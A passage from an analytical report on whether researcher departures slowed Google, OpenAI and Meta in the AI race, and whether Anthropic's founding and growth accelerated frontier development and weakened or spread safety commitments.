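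Caution can't fully explain why Google was slow, though. Advisor Perspectives argues that Google's size also slowed it down. Former employees described several layers of managers who had to approve an idea, and Polosukhin said that Google wouldn't pursue anything smaller than a billion-dollar business. Google took a long time to use the transformer even in Google Translate, an existing product that posed little danger to anyone, and that delay looks more like inertia than caution.

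Neither caution nor inertia about products directly explains why PaLM 2-L scored so poorly. They may have contributed indirectly, because a company that doesn't plan to release a chatbot has less reason to spend heavily on the model behind it. The division between Brain and DeepMind may also have contributed. The Next Web reported that the two groups had developed a rivalry. Google DeepMind (2023) promised greater speed and simpler decisions when it announced their merger. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as an attempt to keep from falling behind.

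The timing fits this explanation. PaLM 2 came out 27 days after the merger, so the divided company must have done nearly all the work on it, and Google closed most of the gap within thirteen months of merging. But Google had owned DeepMind since 2014, and for most of the years the labs were divided, Google was widely regarded as the world leader in AI research. Since the split did no harm in 2017, it can't by itself explain why Google lost its lead in 2022. It may have become harmful only when training the best model began to require a large share of the company's chips and staff. Google also merged the labs during the emergency, while it was changing its priorities in other ways, so the merger's separate effect is impossible to measure.

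Google's reluctance to release products therefore best explains why it lost to ChatGPT, and the division probably made its weak models of 2023 worse. The departures were partly a result of the same reluctance. Shazeer and De Freitas left because Google wouldn't release their chatbot, so anyone who compares Google before and after 2021 will blame their absence for some of the harm the policy caused. Google might still have responded faster if they had stayed, since they had predicted years earlier that chatbots would change how people search, but they had already failed to persuade the company while they worked there.

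### What the recovery shows about losing eight people

Google caught up without the authors. Shazeer was the only one of the eight to come back, in August 2024. Google had already narrowed the gap to 1.6 points that May, so his return can't explain that improvement. It may have contributed to Google's first-place rankings in 2025, because by then he was one of the Gemini project's leaders.

The recovery is evidence that a rich company can, given time, replace even the inventors of its most important technology. But Google might have reached GPT-4's level months sooner if all eight had stayed, and the ECI can't rule that out because its reliable scores begin only in 2023.

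Google's experience is a limited guide to what departures would do elsewhere. Eight people were about 0.1% of its AI staff, so their exits are weak evidence of what would happen if hundreds left together. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022, most of it from search advertising, so it could withstand more than a year behind its main competitor. A lab that depends on investors' confidence might not have as long to recover.

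### What OpenAI got from the paper and from Kaiser

OpenAI took the transformer from a published paper and built GPT-2 and GPT-3 without hiring any of its authors, so keeping all eight at Google would not have kept the idea there. Publishing the paper was normal, since technology companies often shared new methods to get feedback and attract talent. The team's open-source library, Tensor2Tensor, also included a working transformer, and Kaiser led its development, according to IQ.wiki. Google's decision to publish therefore mattered far more to OpenAI's early progress than any resignation.

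Researchers can learn a design from a paper, but it's harder to learn from one which experiment to try next. OpenAI gained some of that judgment when Kaiser joined in 2021. He contributed to GPT-4 and to the programming model Codex, and OpenAI's *Learning Powerful Models*, an announcement of a talk he gave, credits him with "co-developing" its reasoning models. Those models restored OpenAI's lead. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, and Google took 200 days from then to produce a model that beat OpenAI's best.

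It is unknown how much of that was due to Kaiser. A phrase in an event announcement doesn't show how much one person contributed to a project with many developers, and OpenAI might have built the same models without him. Even so, his departure probably helped a Google rival more than any of the others did. The companies that the other seven founded or co-founded had a combined value of about $4.1 billion by July 2023, but none of them has produced a record-setting model in Epoch AI's data. Several weren't trying to, including Character.AI, which built chatbots that play characters such as Socrates.

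Compute is a likely reason joining OpenAI mattered more. If tripling the training compute is worth about four months of progress, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a startup with a hundredth of OpenAI's compute would be about 17 months behind even with equally good methods. At OpenAI, Kaiser could test his ideas on some of the largest computers in the industry from the start. A founder can close this gap by raising enough money, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI.

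## Did OpenAI slow down after the founders of Anthropic left?

OpenAI took more than twice as long to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as it had taken to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Anthropic's founders left during the longer gap, and their exit could have delayed OpenAI by several months, but other factors explain most of the wait. The exit more clearly hurt one branch of safety research than the pace at which OpenAI built more capable models.

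### What the leavers had done

Seven people founded Anthropic, but more than seven left OpenAI to work there. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal, in a 2026 investigation that To Vima republished, count the Amodei siblings and nearly a dozen other employees. Howie Lempel, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, drew up a list from public information that has 13 names on it:

| Who went to Anthropic | Work at OpenAI | GPT-3 author? |
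|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice president of research; led the GPT-3 project | Yes |
| Tom Brown | Led the engineering of GPT-3 | Yes |
| Benjamin Mann | Helped to train GPT-3 and prepare its data | Yes |
| Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan | Scaling laws (Kaplan was a consultant from Johns Hopkins University) | Both |
| Tom Henighan | Scaling laws and safety | Yes |
| Jack Clark | Policy director | Yes |
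| Amanda Askell | Policy | Yes |
| Chris Olah | Led interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network | No |
| Daniela Amodei | Vice president of safety and policy | No |
| Danny Hernandez, Nicholas Joseph and Kamal Ndousse | Policy (Hernandez) and technical research | No |

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the GPT-3 paper, lists its 31 authors and what each did. Eight of them, about a quarter, went to Anthropic.

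That fraction understates the loss. Four people ran the pretraining experiments for GPT-3, and three of them left: Brown, Mann and Dario Amodei. Kaplan and McCandlish had predicted that a giant language model would keep getting better, which was the main reason to build one. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI*, her history of OpenAI, that Amodei then pushed to use all 10,000 chips in Microsoft's new supercomputer at once, while many colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. If a lab depends on a few people's judgement about what to try next, losing these people should have hurt OpenAI badly.

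But OpenAI kept others who mattered just as much, including Alec Radford, whose research had started the GPT series; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had pushed for larger models early on; and the six engineers who had adapted its computing clusters to run GPT-3.

### Safety, credit and power

OpenAI's announcement attributed the split to a preference for research over products, but Anthropic's founders say they left over safety. *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of Hao's book, largely supports them. It describes a basic disagreement over how seriously to take the risk of AI devastating civilisation, and Amodei's alarm that Altman had not been open about OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. Hao also thinks Amodei wanted more control over how AI developed.

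Hagey and Jin describe more personal grievances. Amodei felt Altman played down his role in the company's success. A meeting early in 2020 ended in shouting after Altman accused the Amodei siblings of plotting against him. When Altman went to Amodei's house late that year to ask him to stay, Amodei said that to do so he would have to report directly to the board, and that he couldn't work with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

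At a May 2026 court hearing in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer confronted Altman with accusations by Amodei and other former associates, according to Parameter. Altman testified that he was honest and trustworthy, Fortune (2026) reported. This testimony is relevant to why people left, but it provides little evidence about whether OpenAI's research then slowed.

The quarrel matters when estimating how OpenAI would have done had the Amodeis stayed, because the lab would not have been harmonious. Daniela Amodei, who had led the language project with Radford, once offered to step down from it rather than let Brockman join. Executives who spend months fighting over who may work on what probably waste some of their researchers' time too, and the departures ended that fight.

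Dario Amodei's views also complicate the comparison. Hao reports that he wanted OpenAI to scale up its language models as fast as possible but not to release them immediately. If he had stayed and got his way, OpenAI might have trained GPT-4 sooner but released it later than it did.

### What OpenAI produced before and after

| Model | Date | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Writes text; 1.5 billion parameters |
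| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Writes text; 175 billion parameters |
| *Amodei's exit* | *December 2020* | |
| CLIP and DALL·E | January 2021 | Match images with captions; draw images from a description |
| Codex | August 2021 | Writes computer code |
| InstructGPT | January 2022 | A version of GPT-3 that follows instructions |
| GPT-3.5 | Trained around early 2022 | Writes text; the model behind the first ChatGPT |
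| GPT-4 | Trained by about August 2022, released March 2023 | Writes text and can also read images |

OpenAI kept releasing models after the founders of Anthropic left, but some of these releases are weak evidence of how well it coped, because the earlier staff had done much of the work. CLIP and DALL·E came out a week after OpenAI announced Amodei's departure. Codex and InstructGPT came later but grew out of older projects. Hao writes that code generation and reinforcement learning from human feedback both began at OpenAI as safety projects. OpenAI made InstructGPT using the second method, in which people compare a model's answers and training then rewards the model for producing the kind they prefer.

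GPT-4 is a much better test because OpenAI trained this new, larger model almost entirely after Anthropic's founders left, without most of the people who had run the equivalent experiments for GPT-3.

OpenAI published the first GPT in June 2018. GPT-2 followed after 8 months, GPT-3 after another 15, and GPT-4 after another 34. Someone who looked only at the release dates might conclude that OpenAI had lost more than a year and a half. But those 34 months include long stretches in which the missing people can't have been the problem:

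| Stretch | Length |
|---|---|
| GPT-3's publication to the exit | 7 months |
| The exit to the end of GPT-4's training | about 20 months |
| The end of training to GPT-4's release | about 7 months |

Amodei and his colleagues were still at OpenAI during the first stretch, and OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 by the start of the last one. If their exit delayed the training, the delay must have occurred in the 20 months between.

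### Why GPT-4 took so long

The last seven months before GPT-4's release were mostly a deliberate delay. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), Brockman said that GPT-4 had finished training in "August or so" of 2022 and that OpenAI then delayed its launch by six months. The company wanted to release ChatGPT first, with the weaker GPT-3.5, to test its systems for serving users before releasing the better model. Ryan Lowe, an OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2023) that the company also spent those months making GPT-4 safer and easier to use. A bigger safety staff might have finished sooner, but the six-month delay doesn't show that OpenAI had become less able to build models.

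About 27 months passed between GPT-3's publication and the end of GPT-4's training. If OpenAI could have trained every generation in the 15 months that GPT-3 took, GPT-4 would have been ready in August 2021, a year earlier. A year is a reasonable but very generous upper limit on the delay from the departures, since it assumes that a larger model takes no longer to build. The gaps had been growing even while Amodei was there. They went from 8 months to 15 and then to 27, each a little less than double the one before. Three gaps are too few to establish a rule, and the last is slightly too short because GPT-3 must have finished training some time before its paper appeared. Still, the sequence doesn't suggest that OpenAI suddenly slowed relative to its earlier trend.

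OpenAI's explanation is that it was rebuilding almost everything. TechPowerUp's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-4, Claims to Outperform Humans in Certain Academic Benchmarks* quotes the company's announcement, which describes two years of work on new training software and a supercomputer designed with Microsoft's cloud division, Azure. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 as the first "test run" of the new system and fixed the bugs it found before training GPT-4.

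Two years before March 2023 is early 2021, so the rebuild began very soon after the exit. Brown, Mann and Amodei had helped to write the software that trained GPT-3, and their successors may have found it easier to start again than to maintain other people's code. If so, losing them accounted for some of the time spent on the rebuild. But OpenAI would have needed new software for a much larger machine anyway, and losing 13 colleagues would not have been a reason to design one. Even if everyone had stayed, OpenAI probably could not have trained GPT-4 before that machine was ready.

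OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a further reason for the rebuild. Engineers can tune a small model by training it many times with different settings, but a run as large as GPT-4's is too expensive to repeat. OpenAI therefore wanted methods that would behave the same way at every size, so that it could experiment on small models and predict how the large one would turn out. It fitted the formula

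L(C) = aC^b + c,

where L is the model's error in predicting text, C is the compute used in training, c is the error that no amount of compute would remove, and a and b are constants that come from fitting the curve to small models. The constant b is negative, so the error falls as compute rises. If b were −0.1, for example, ten times as much compute would remove about a fifth of the avoidable error, and a thousand times as much would remove half. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final error accurately in this way, and some of its programming results too, from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute.

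The report credits this form of the equation to a paper whose first author, Tom Henighan, had gone to Anthropic. OpenAI could still use scaling laws after several of their discoverers left, much as it had been able to use Google's transformer without hiring the inventors. It did lose whatever those people would have discovered next at OpenAI, and release dates can't show how much that was worth.

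GPT-4's greater scale probably also explains some of the wait, but OpenAI kept the model's size and training compute secret, partly because of competition. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the wait was due to the bigger model and how much to the loss of staff. A delay of three to six months could easily have gone unnoticed in the 20 months after the exit. A full year's delay is much less likely, given how much of that time OpenAI needed for the new machine and software.

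### Who took over

OpenAI mostly replaced the people who left with people it already employed. Mira Murati took on the wider management role described earlier, and Sutskever remained chief scientist. The GPT-4 technical report lists Jakub Pachocki as overall lead for pretraining, and SemiAnalysis names him and a colleague, Szymon Sidor, among the model's key leaders. Four people had run GPT-3's pretraining experiments, and Nick Ryder, the only one who stayed, led the work on GPT-4's architecture and data. Brockman, whom the Amodeis had kept off the language project, led infrastructure.

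These people had experience with large projects, though not all of it was in language. Pachocki, Sidor and Brockman had worked on OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2. According to Contrary Research, that project ran on hundreds of graphics chips and tens of thousands of processor cores, and such early investments let OpenAI's researchers run big experiments reliably. OpenAI had also dissolved its robotics team in 2020, and the team's leader, Wojciech Zaremba, moved to the GPT models, according to *Only 4 of OpenAI’s 11 Founders Are Still With the Company* (2024). A lab with several ambitious projects can close one and move its staff to another, which gives it more people to draw on than a lab with a single project.

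The new team did well. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 75.2% for the best model from outside OpenAI. It also passed a simulated bar exam with a score near the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5 had scored near the bottom 10%. OpenAI had lost three of its four lead experimenters for pretraining, but it found that GPT-4's exam results came mainly from pretraining and owed little to later training with human feedback.

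This is the strongest evidence that OpenAI could replace the founders of Anthropic, but compute may make it look stronger than it is. Pachocki told Fortune that GPT-4's improved accuracy seemed to come partly from its greater size and larger body of training data. A lab with enough money and chips can get both, so the new supercomputer could have made up for somewhat weaker methods.

Manheim argues in *How OpenAI - and Sam Altman - Fumbled the Biggest Tech Lead in History* that OpenAI lost its monopoly on the expertise needed to build large language models when a dozen key employees left. GPT-4's success does not rule out this kind of harm, because OpenAI could have trained the model on the same day and still have been worse off now that another company knew how to do it.

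### Did OpenAI lose its safety researchers?

In August 2022 Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, published *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*. It lists as a misconception the claim that most of the people working on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) had left for Anthropic. By Hilton's count, four of the seven people on the main alignment team at the time of the split still worked at OpenAI, and none worked at Anthropic.

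Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that this was literally true but misleading, because many people who had joined OpenAI out of concern for safety worked in other roles, including engineering. As he understood it, a substantial number of them left around the same time as Amodei, some for Anthropic and others for the safety group Redwood Research or their own projects. He had also heard that Amodei took two of OpenAI's four top engineers, but said he didn't know the details.

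In a second reply, which listed names, Lempel also accepted Hilton's count but thought the loss looked larger given people's seniority. The alignment team had lost its leader, Paul Christiano, who didn't go to Anthropic. Dario and Daniela Amodei had overseen safety work but weren't on the team, and Olah had run interpretability separately. Lempel cautioned that he had no inside view of OpenAI and had relied partly on LinkedIn, which is a poor guide to what someone contributed. Hilton then added to the post that the count was not a complete picture of the split.

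Hilton, Habryka and Lempel disagreed more about whom to count than about the facts. Hilton was right that the alignment team survived, and Habryka and Lempel were right that a team's membership list leaves out the executives who protect its work and the engineers who sympathise with it. Reading Hilton's account calls for some caution because Altman and Murati had reviewed a draft. In December 2023 Hilton wrote that he regretted bringing up the split because he hadn't done it justice, and that he had only meant to show that OpenAI had kept its capacity for alignment research. In March 2026 he added that many of the post's claims were no longer true of OpenAI, and warned readers that its leaders tended to make misleading statements.

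OpenAI hired new safety researchers. Jan Leike came from DeepMind in early 2021 to lead the alignment team. He was a natural successor to Christiano, with whom he had written a 2017 paper on training AI systems from human preferences. Richard Ngo joined to work on the future of AI. According to Hao, a growing community of people worried about AI refilled OpenAI's safety teams and also supplied Anthropic with staff. By Hilton's rough figures, OpenAI had about 30 alignment researchers and about 100 people working on capabilities by August 2022.

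OpenAI found new people to train its next model, but it let most of its interpretability research lapse after Olah, who led that work, left. Hilton wrote that most of this research stopped after the split, and that several members of Olah's old team were still at OpenAI, though most of them had moved to other work. This is a discouraging result for an employee who hopes to slow a lab by leaving.

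## Did the founding of Anthropic speed up the race?

Anthropic has probably sped up AI development, but most of the effect seems to be recent. In 2022, rumours about its chatbot apparently helped prompt OpenAI to release ChatGPT up to three and a half months early. From 2023 to 2025, Anthropic's models did little to advance the frontier directly. Since late 2025, OpenAI has changed its priorities to compete with Anthropic's programming tools, and Anthropic's spending on compute has grown large enough to affect the whole industry.

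### What a new rival changes

A lab with no close competitor can spend months testing a finished model before releasing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Once a competitor might release something similar, the lab could lose customers every month it waits. A new rival can therefore lead labs to release models sooner, even if nobody's research has become faster.

A new lab may also attract money that would not otherwise have gone into AI, for example from investors who missed their chance to back the leader. It runs its own experiments, and when one succeeds, other labs learn what is worth pursuing, often just by looking at the product. It also makes promises to be cautious harder to keep, because a lab that stops has one more competitor that might continue.

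An early release brings one date forward and may change little afterwards, but extra money and better research tools can speed up development year after year.

### Was ChatGPT rushed out because of Claude?

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in early 2022. By its own later account, it kept Claude from the public to do safety research. OpenAI was developing assistants too, and its managers at one point considered launching one alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told staff to get one ready as fast as possible. One person recalled suddenly having two weeks to ship it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. This account comes from a June 2026 Reuters investigation, republished by Inside Retail, that relied on four unnamed people.

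An article that Khaleej Times carried in early 2023 supports part of the story. Three people with knowledge of OpenAI said that it had planned to release GPT-4 early that year with a few chatbots, but that some executives feared other companies would release theirs first. The executives also wanted user feedback, so OpenAI updated an older, unreleased chatbot. The article agrees with the later account about the hurry and the fear of competitors, but it doesn't single out Anthropic. Google was another obvious candidate, since it had publicly described its chatbot LaMDA.

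OpenAI also came close to not releasing ChatGPT, according to a Forbes article that Willison (2025) quotes. Brockman told Forbes that nobody at OpenAI had been "that enamored by it." If the decision was that close, a rumour could have been enough to prompt the release. Brockman has since said that OpenAI launched ChatGPT to test its systems before releasing GPT-4, but the rumour could have been a reason too.

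There is therefore good evidence that fear of competitors hurried ChatGPT's release, and moderate evidence that Anthropic in particular set off the final rush. The people who identified Anthropic as the cause were anonymous and spoke more than three years later, when OpenAI and Anthropic were bitter rivals. Nobody has shown that OpenAI would have waited until March without the rumour.

The evidence for Anthropic's claim of restraint comes mainly from Anthropic, and outsiders can't tell how close the 2022 model was to being ready. If the claim and the Reuters account are both true, Claude sped up the race even though Anthropic withheld it, because a rumour was enough to make OpenAI react.

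OpenAI avoided a delay of at most 104 days, the time between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Had OpenAI waited, Google's emergency response would probably have started later by a similar amount. According to an article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, ChatGPT probably pushed other companies to deploy their models, as Google did with Bard. But OpenAI had already trained GPT-4, and Pichai has said that Google would have launched a chatbot within months anyway. The rush therefore probably brought the boom forward by a few months at most.

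### Who took the lead after GPT-4?

GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. Claude 3 Opus scored 126.51 to GPT-4's 126.19, a difference well within the error of both scores. According to Epoch AI, it was the first of 17 models to take the lead after GPT-4 by July 2026. Those models held the lead for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 held it longest, at 98 days.

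The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives two readings of these figures: GPT-4 was unusually far ahead when it came out, and competition has become much fiercer since. Anthropic's part in that competition is smaller than the number of new leaders suggests. The scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026 also give 17 leaders after GPT-4, and most of them came from OpenAI:

| Company | Models that took the lead | Days in the lead, 29 February 2024 to 1 September 2026 |
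|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 | 668 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 208 |
| Google | 2 | 39 |

An OpenAI model replaced another OpenAI model in eight of the 17 changes. The lead passed from one company to another in the other nine, of which five involved Anthropic and four involved Google.

Removing every Claude model from the list gives an estimate of Anthropic's direct contribution. GPT-4's lead would have lasted only 40 days longer, because OpenAI beat it with a new version of GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 130 points that June, and without it no model would have reached that level until OpenAI released o1-mini twelve weeks later. But o1-mini scored 6.6 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the top score in September 2024 would have been the same without Claude.

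Claude Fable 5, the third Anthropic model to take the lead, came out in June 2026. It was 0.3 points behind OpenAI's best model in the July scores but 0.8 points ahead in the September scores, so 84 of Anthropic's 208 days in the lead depend on a small revision to the scores.

Deleting Claude from the list leaves out any effect on other labs' decisions, which may matter more. OpenAI might have released its models later with less competition. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-testing company Arena, told Reuters that he expects OpenAI to follow every Anthropic release and vice versa. Some release dates fit this pattern. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day in February 2026, and GPT-5.5 followed Claude Opus 4.7 by a week in April. However, both companies now release models so often that some of these pairs would occur by chance.

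Reasoning models explain much of the rest, because the frontier moves more than twice as fast with them. A model two points ahead of all others should keep its lead for four months at the old pace of 6 points a year, but for only about seven weeks at the new pace of 14, even with the same number of competitors. OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and Amodei moved Anthropic's researchers onto them around late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's success, according to Reuters. Anthropic therefore followed the largest known speed-up in the index rather than starting it.

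More compute also raised scores at every leading lab, and public data can't separate its effect from that of rivalry. Labs buy compute partly to keep up with one another, so the two are connected.

### Did Anthropic bring in more money?

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company had also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That spending is growing about fourfold a year, while OpenAI's is growing threefold.

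Anthropic also raised $65 billion from investors in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, higher than OpenAI's for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026).

Only the part of this money that would not have gone to another AI lab counts as acceleration. If Anthropic had never existed, some of its customers and investors would have put their money into OpenAI or Google instead. Chips are also scarce in the short run, so when Anthropic rents one, there is often one fewer for a competitor. Over several years, though, manufacturers respond to demand, and an extra customer that spends $40 billion a year gives them a strong reason to build more. Epoch estimates that the computing power of the Google-designed AI chips that Broadcom ships doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

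Dividing a fixed supply of chips between two labs can even slow the frontier. By Ho and colleagues' estimate (four months of progress for each tripling of compute), a lab that absorbed an equally large competitor and used all its chips for training would gain

4 × (log 2 / log 3) ≈ 2.5 months.

The split would speed up the frontier only if rivalry attracted enough extra money, or produced enough extra ideas, to make up for that loss. By 2026 the extra money alone was probably enough. In 2021, when Anthropic was small, OpenAI lost people rather than chips to the split.

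### Ideas that pass between rivals

Anthropic's clearest influence on another lab's work was in programming tools. In late 2025, Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software. Reuters reported that OpenAI responded by moving more resources into its competing product, Codex, and into software for businesses.

Competition over coding agents could speed up AI research, because AI researchers write a lot of code. Epoch found that use of coding agents by OpenAI's own researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Heavy use doesn't prove that their research is going faster. But if the agents do speed it up, Anthropic has had a larger effect than its 208 days at the top of the index would suggest, because it made OpenAI compete harder over them.

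Anthropic also appears to be speeding up. A group quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) said the company was developing its systems twice as quickly in November 2026 as a year earlier.

### The founders' defence

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". The argument is that powerful AI is coming whatever Anthropic does, so it is better to have a careful company among the leaders. That company can show that safety measures are affordable, and staff, customers and governments will then press its competitors to adopt them.

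Some competitors adopted safety measures similar to Anthropic's. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous. OpenAI published a comparable framework three months later, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. In October 2026 Anthropic gave staff of the evaluation group METR access much like its own employees have, and a month later OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR.

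The order of events suggests copying but doesn't prove it. The British government was also asking labs for safety policies in 2023, and METR had tested OpenAI's internal monitoring before the 2026 announcements. Even so, in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long and mostly hostile critique, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, and that commercial success helps the company influence policy.

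Amodei also points to what Anthropic has given up. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, it held back its Mythos model for four months and refused to sell to companies under Chinese state control. Mythos is the best example of what being at the frontier makes possible. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an early version could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and let selected partners use it to fix bugs before the public had access. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 major organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities that June, more than three and a half times the pre-Mythos record. If a less patient company had built the model first, attackers might have had it at the same time as those partners. But the rivalry also shortens the time before another lab builds something similar, so although Anthropic handled the danger well,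 it may have helped create it.

### The pause commitment and the November statement

Anthropic's original policy committed it to stop if it couldn't make a new model safe enough. In February 2026 the company dropped that promise and would no longer hold back on its own merely because it didn't yet know how to make a model safe (Goldman, 2026). In *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, Goldman attributes this change, and OpenAI's removal of its explicit ban on military uses in 2024, to competitive pressure.

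The change badly weakens the founders' defence. Other labs had copied the form of Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic itself dropped the policy's most demanding promise. A careful lab's refusal to serve a customer can also be ineffective. When Anthropic failed to reach an agreement with the Pentagon in early 2026, OpenAI announced its own deal, so the military still obtained a frontier model.

On 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised a public statement against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first." It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company." The signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Some signers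 want AI built as fast as possible, so they can't all have objected to the speed.

*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the organisers' three charges against Anthropic: that it presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage while warning the public about it, that it abandoned its commitment to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. If true, the lobbying charge counts against the argument that Anthropic's commercial success gives it a good influence on policy.

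Twelve days later Amodei published an essay announcing steps that addressed some of this criticism. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January and would wait 14 days before using any new model to help improve future ones, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up. Amodei wants other companies to take similar steps.

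At the frontier's recent pace, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points on the ECI, twice Claude Fable 5's margin over OpenAI in September. The delay is a real sacrifice for Anthropic, but it will slow the frontier very little unless other labs also delay. CA23 makes a related objection to the whole strategy. Anthropic seems to be counting on a lead that it can later give up to do safety research, and CA23 predicts that lead will be less than a month. Fable 5's margin in September was equal to about three weeks of progress.

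Anthropic's shares rose on the news that it was delaying its next AI model, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it does count against the idea that delaying a release always hurts a listed company.

Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be the best available choice and still not be good enough. That fits this mixed record and may well be true, but it leaves open whether the world would be safer with one fewer frontier lab.

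### What if the founders had stayed?

If Anthropic's founders had stayed, OpenAI might have trained GPT-4 a few months sooner without releasing it any earlier. OpenAI would also have had more time to be careful, since Google was far behind in 2023 and there would have been no Claude to compete with. Whether it would have used that time depends on who won the arguments inside the company, and the founders left because they thought they were losing those arguments.

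Even if Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI in 2020, the company is unlikely to have been happily united. In November 2023, after dismissing Altman, the board spoke briefly with Amodei about merging the two labs under his leadership. Reuters reported that news of the idea infuriated many OpenAI employees. Some of the founders would probably have left later anyway, with the same skills and in a market with far more money for new AI companies.

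For employees thinking of leaving today, it is more useful to compare what happened with a scenario in which the founders left OpenAI but never started a frontier lab. OpenAI would have lost the same people. ChatGPT might have come out a few months later, and the frontier in 2025 would probably have been about where it was. By late 2026 the difference would be much larger, because the industry would lack some of Anthropic's $40 billion a year in compute spending, the competition over programming tools, and the early access to Mythos that let defenders fix their software first. Founding Anthropic gave the founders influence over how frontier AI is built, but the company contributed more to the race as it grew.

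## Did Meta fall behind because the authors of LLaMA left to found Mistral?

The departures probably aren't why Meta fell behind. Meta came closest to the frontier in July 2024, more than a year after Mistral's founders left. It fell well behind in 2025 mainly because it was late to adopt reasoning models, and Mistral was just as late. The departures probably hurt Meta in the short run, since Mistral had better models than Meta for four months in the winter of 2023–24.

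### What LLaMA was and how many of its authors left

In February 2023, researchers at FAIR, Meta's research lab, released LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Labs at the time mostly tried to get the best model from a fixed amount of training compute. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril et al., 2023) argued that this ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, since a small model trained for longer costs less to run than a larger one that performs equally well. Earlier research had recommended training a 10-billion-parameter model on about 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The LLaMA team trained its 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens and found that it was still improving. The 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3, which was more than ten times as large, on most benchmarks.

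LLaMA was an efficient model but not a frontier one. GPT-4 came out 18 days later and scored 16.5 points higher on the ECI than the largest LLaMA. Meta was therefore already far behind OpenAI when Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix left to start Mistral.

The LLaMA paper has 14 authors. TechRepublic's *Will Meta’s Retention Issues Put Its Llama AI in Jeopardy?* repeats Business Insider's count that only three remained at Meta: Hugo Touvron, Xavier Martinet and Faisal Azhar. Maginative's *Meta Splits AI Division to Speed Up Product Rollouts Amid Talent Exodus* gives the same count and adds that Mistral had recruited five. Mistral's own papers suggest that the five include its co-founders Lample and Lacroix. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) lists both of them, along with Marie-Anne Lachaux and Thibaut Lavril, and *Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adds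 Baptiste Rozière. No other LLaMA author appears on either paper. Of the other six who left Meta, Aurélien Rodriguez went to Aidan Gomez's company, Cohere.

### Who built the later Llamas

Meta lost the LLaMA authors gradually. A separate group called GenAI built Llama 2. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) lists 68 authors, six of whom had also worked on the first LLaMA. Two of the six, Lachaux and Lavril, were on Mistral's first paper three months later. Rozière and Rodriguez stayed longer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) lists both as core contributors, meaning they worked on Llama 3 for at least two thirds of the project.

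The Llama 2 team kept most of the original LLaMA design and training method. It trained on 40% more data, doubled the amount of text the model could take in at once, and added a version trained for conversation. The largest model's score on the MMLU test rose from 63.4% to 68.9%. Meta could keep using what the departed researchers had worked out, as OpenAI had with scaling laws.

### Meta's distance from the frontier

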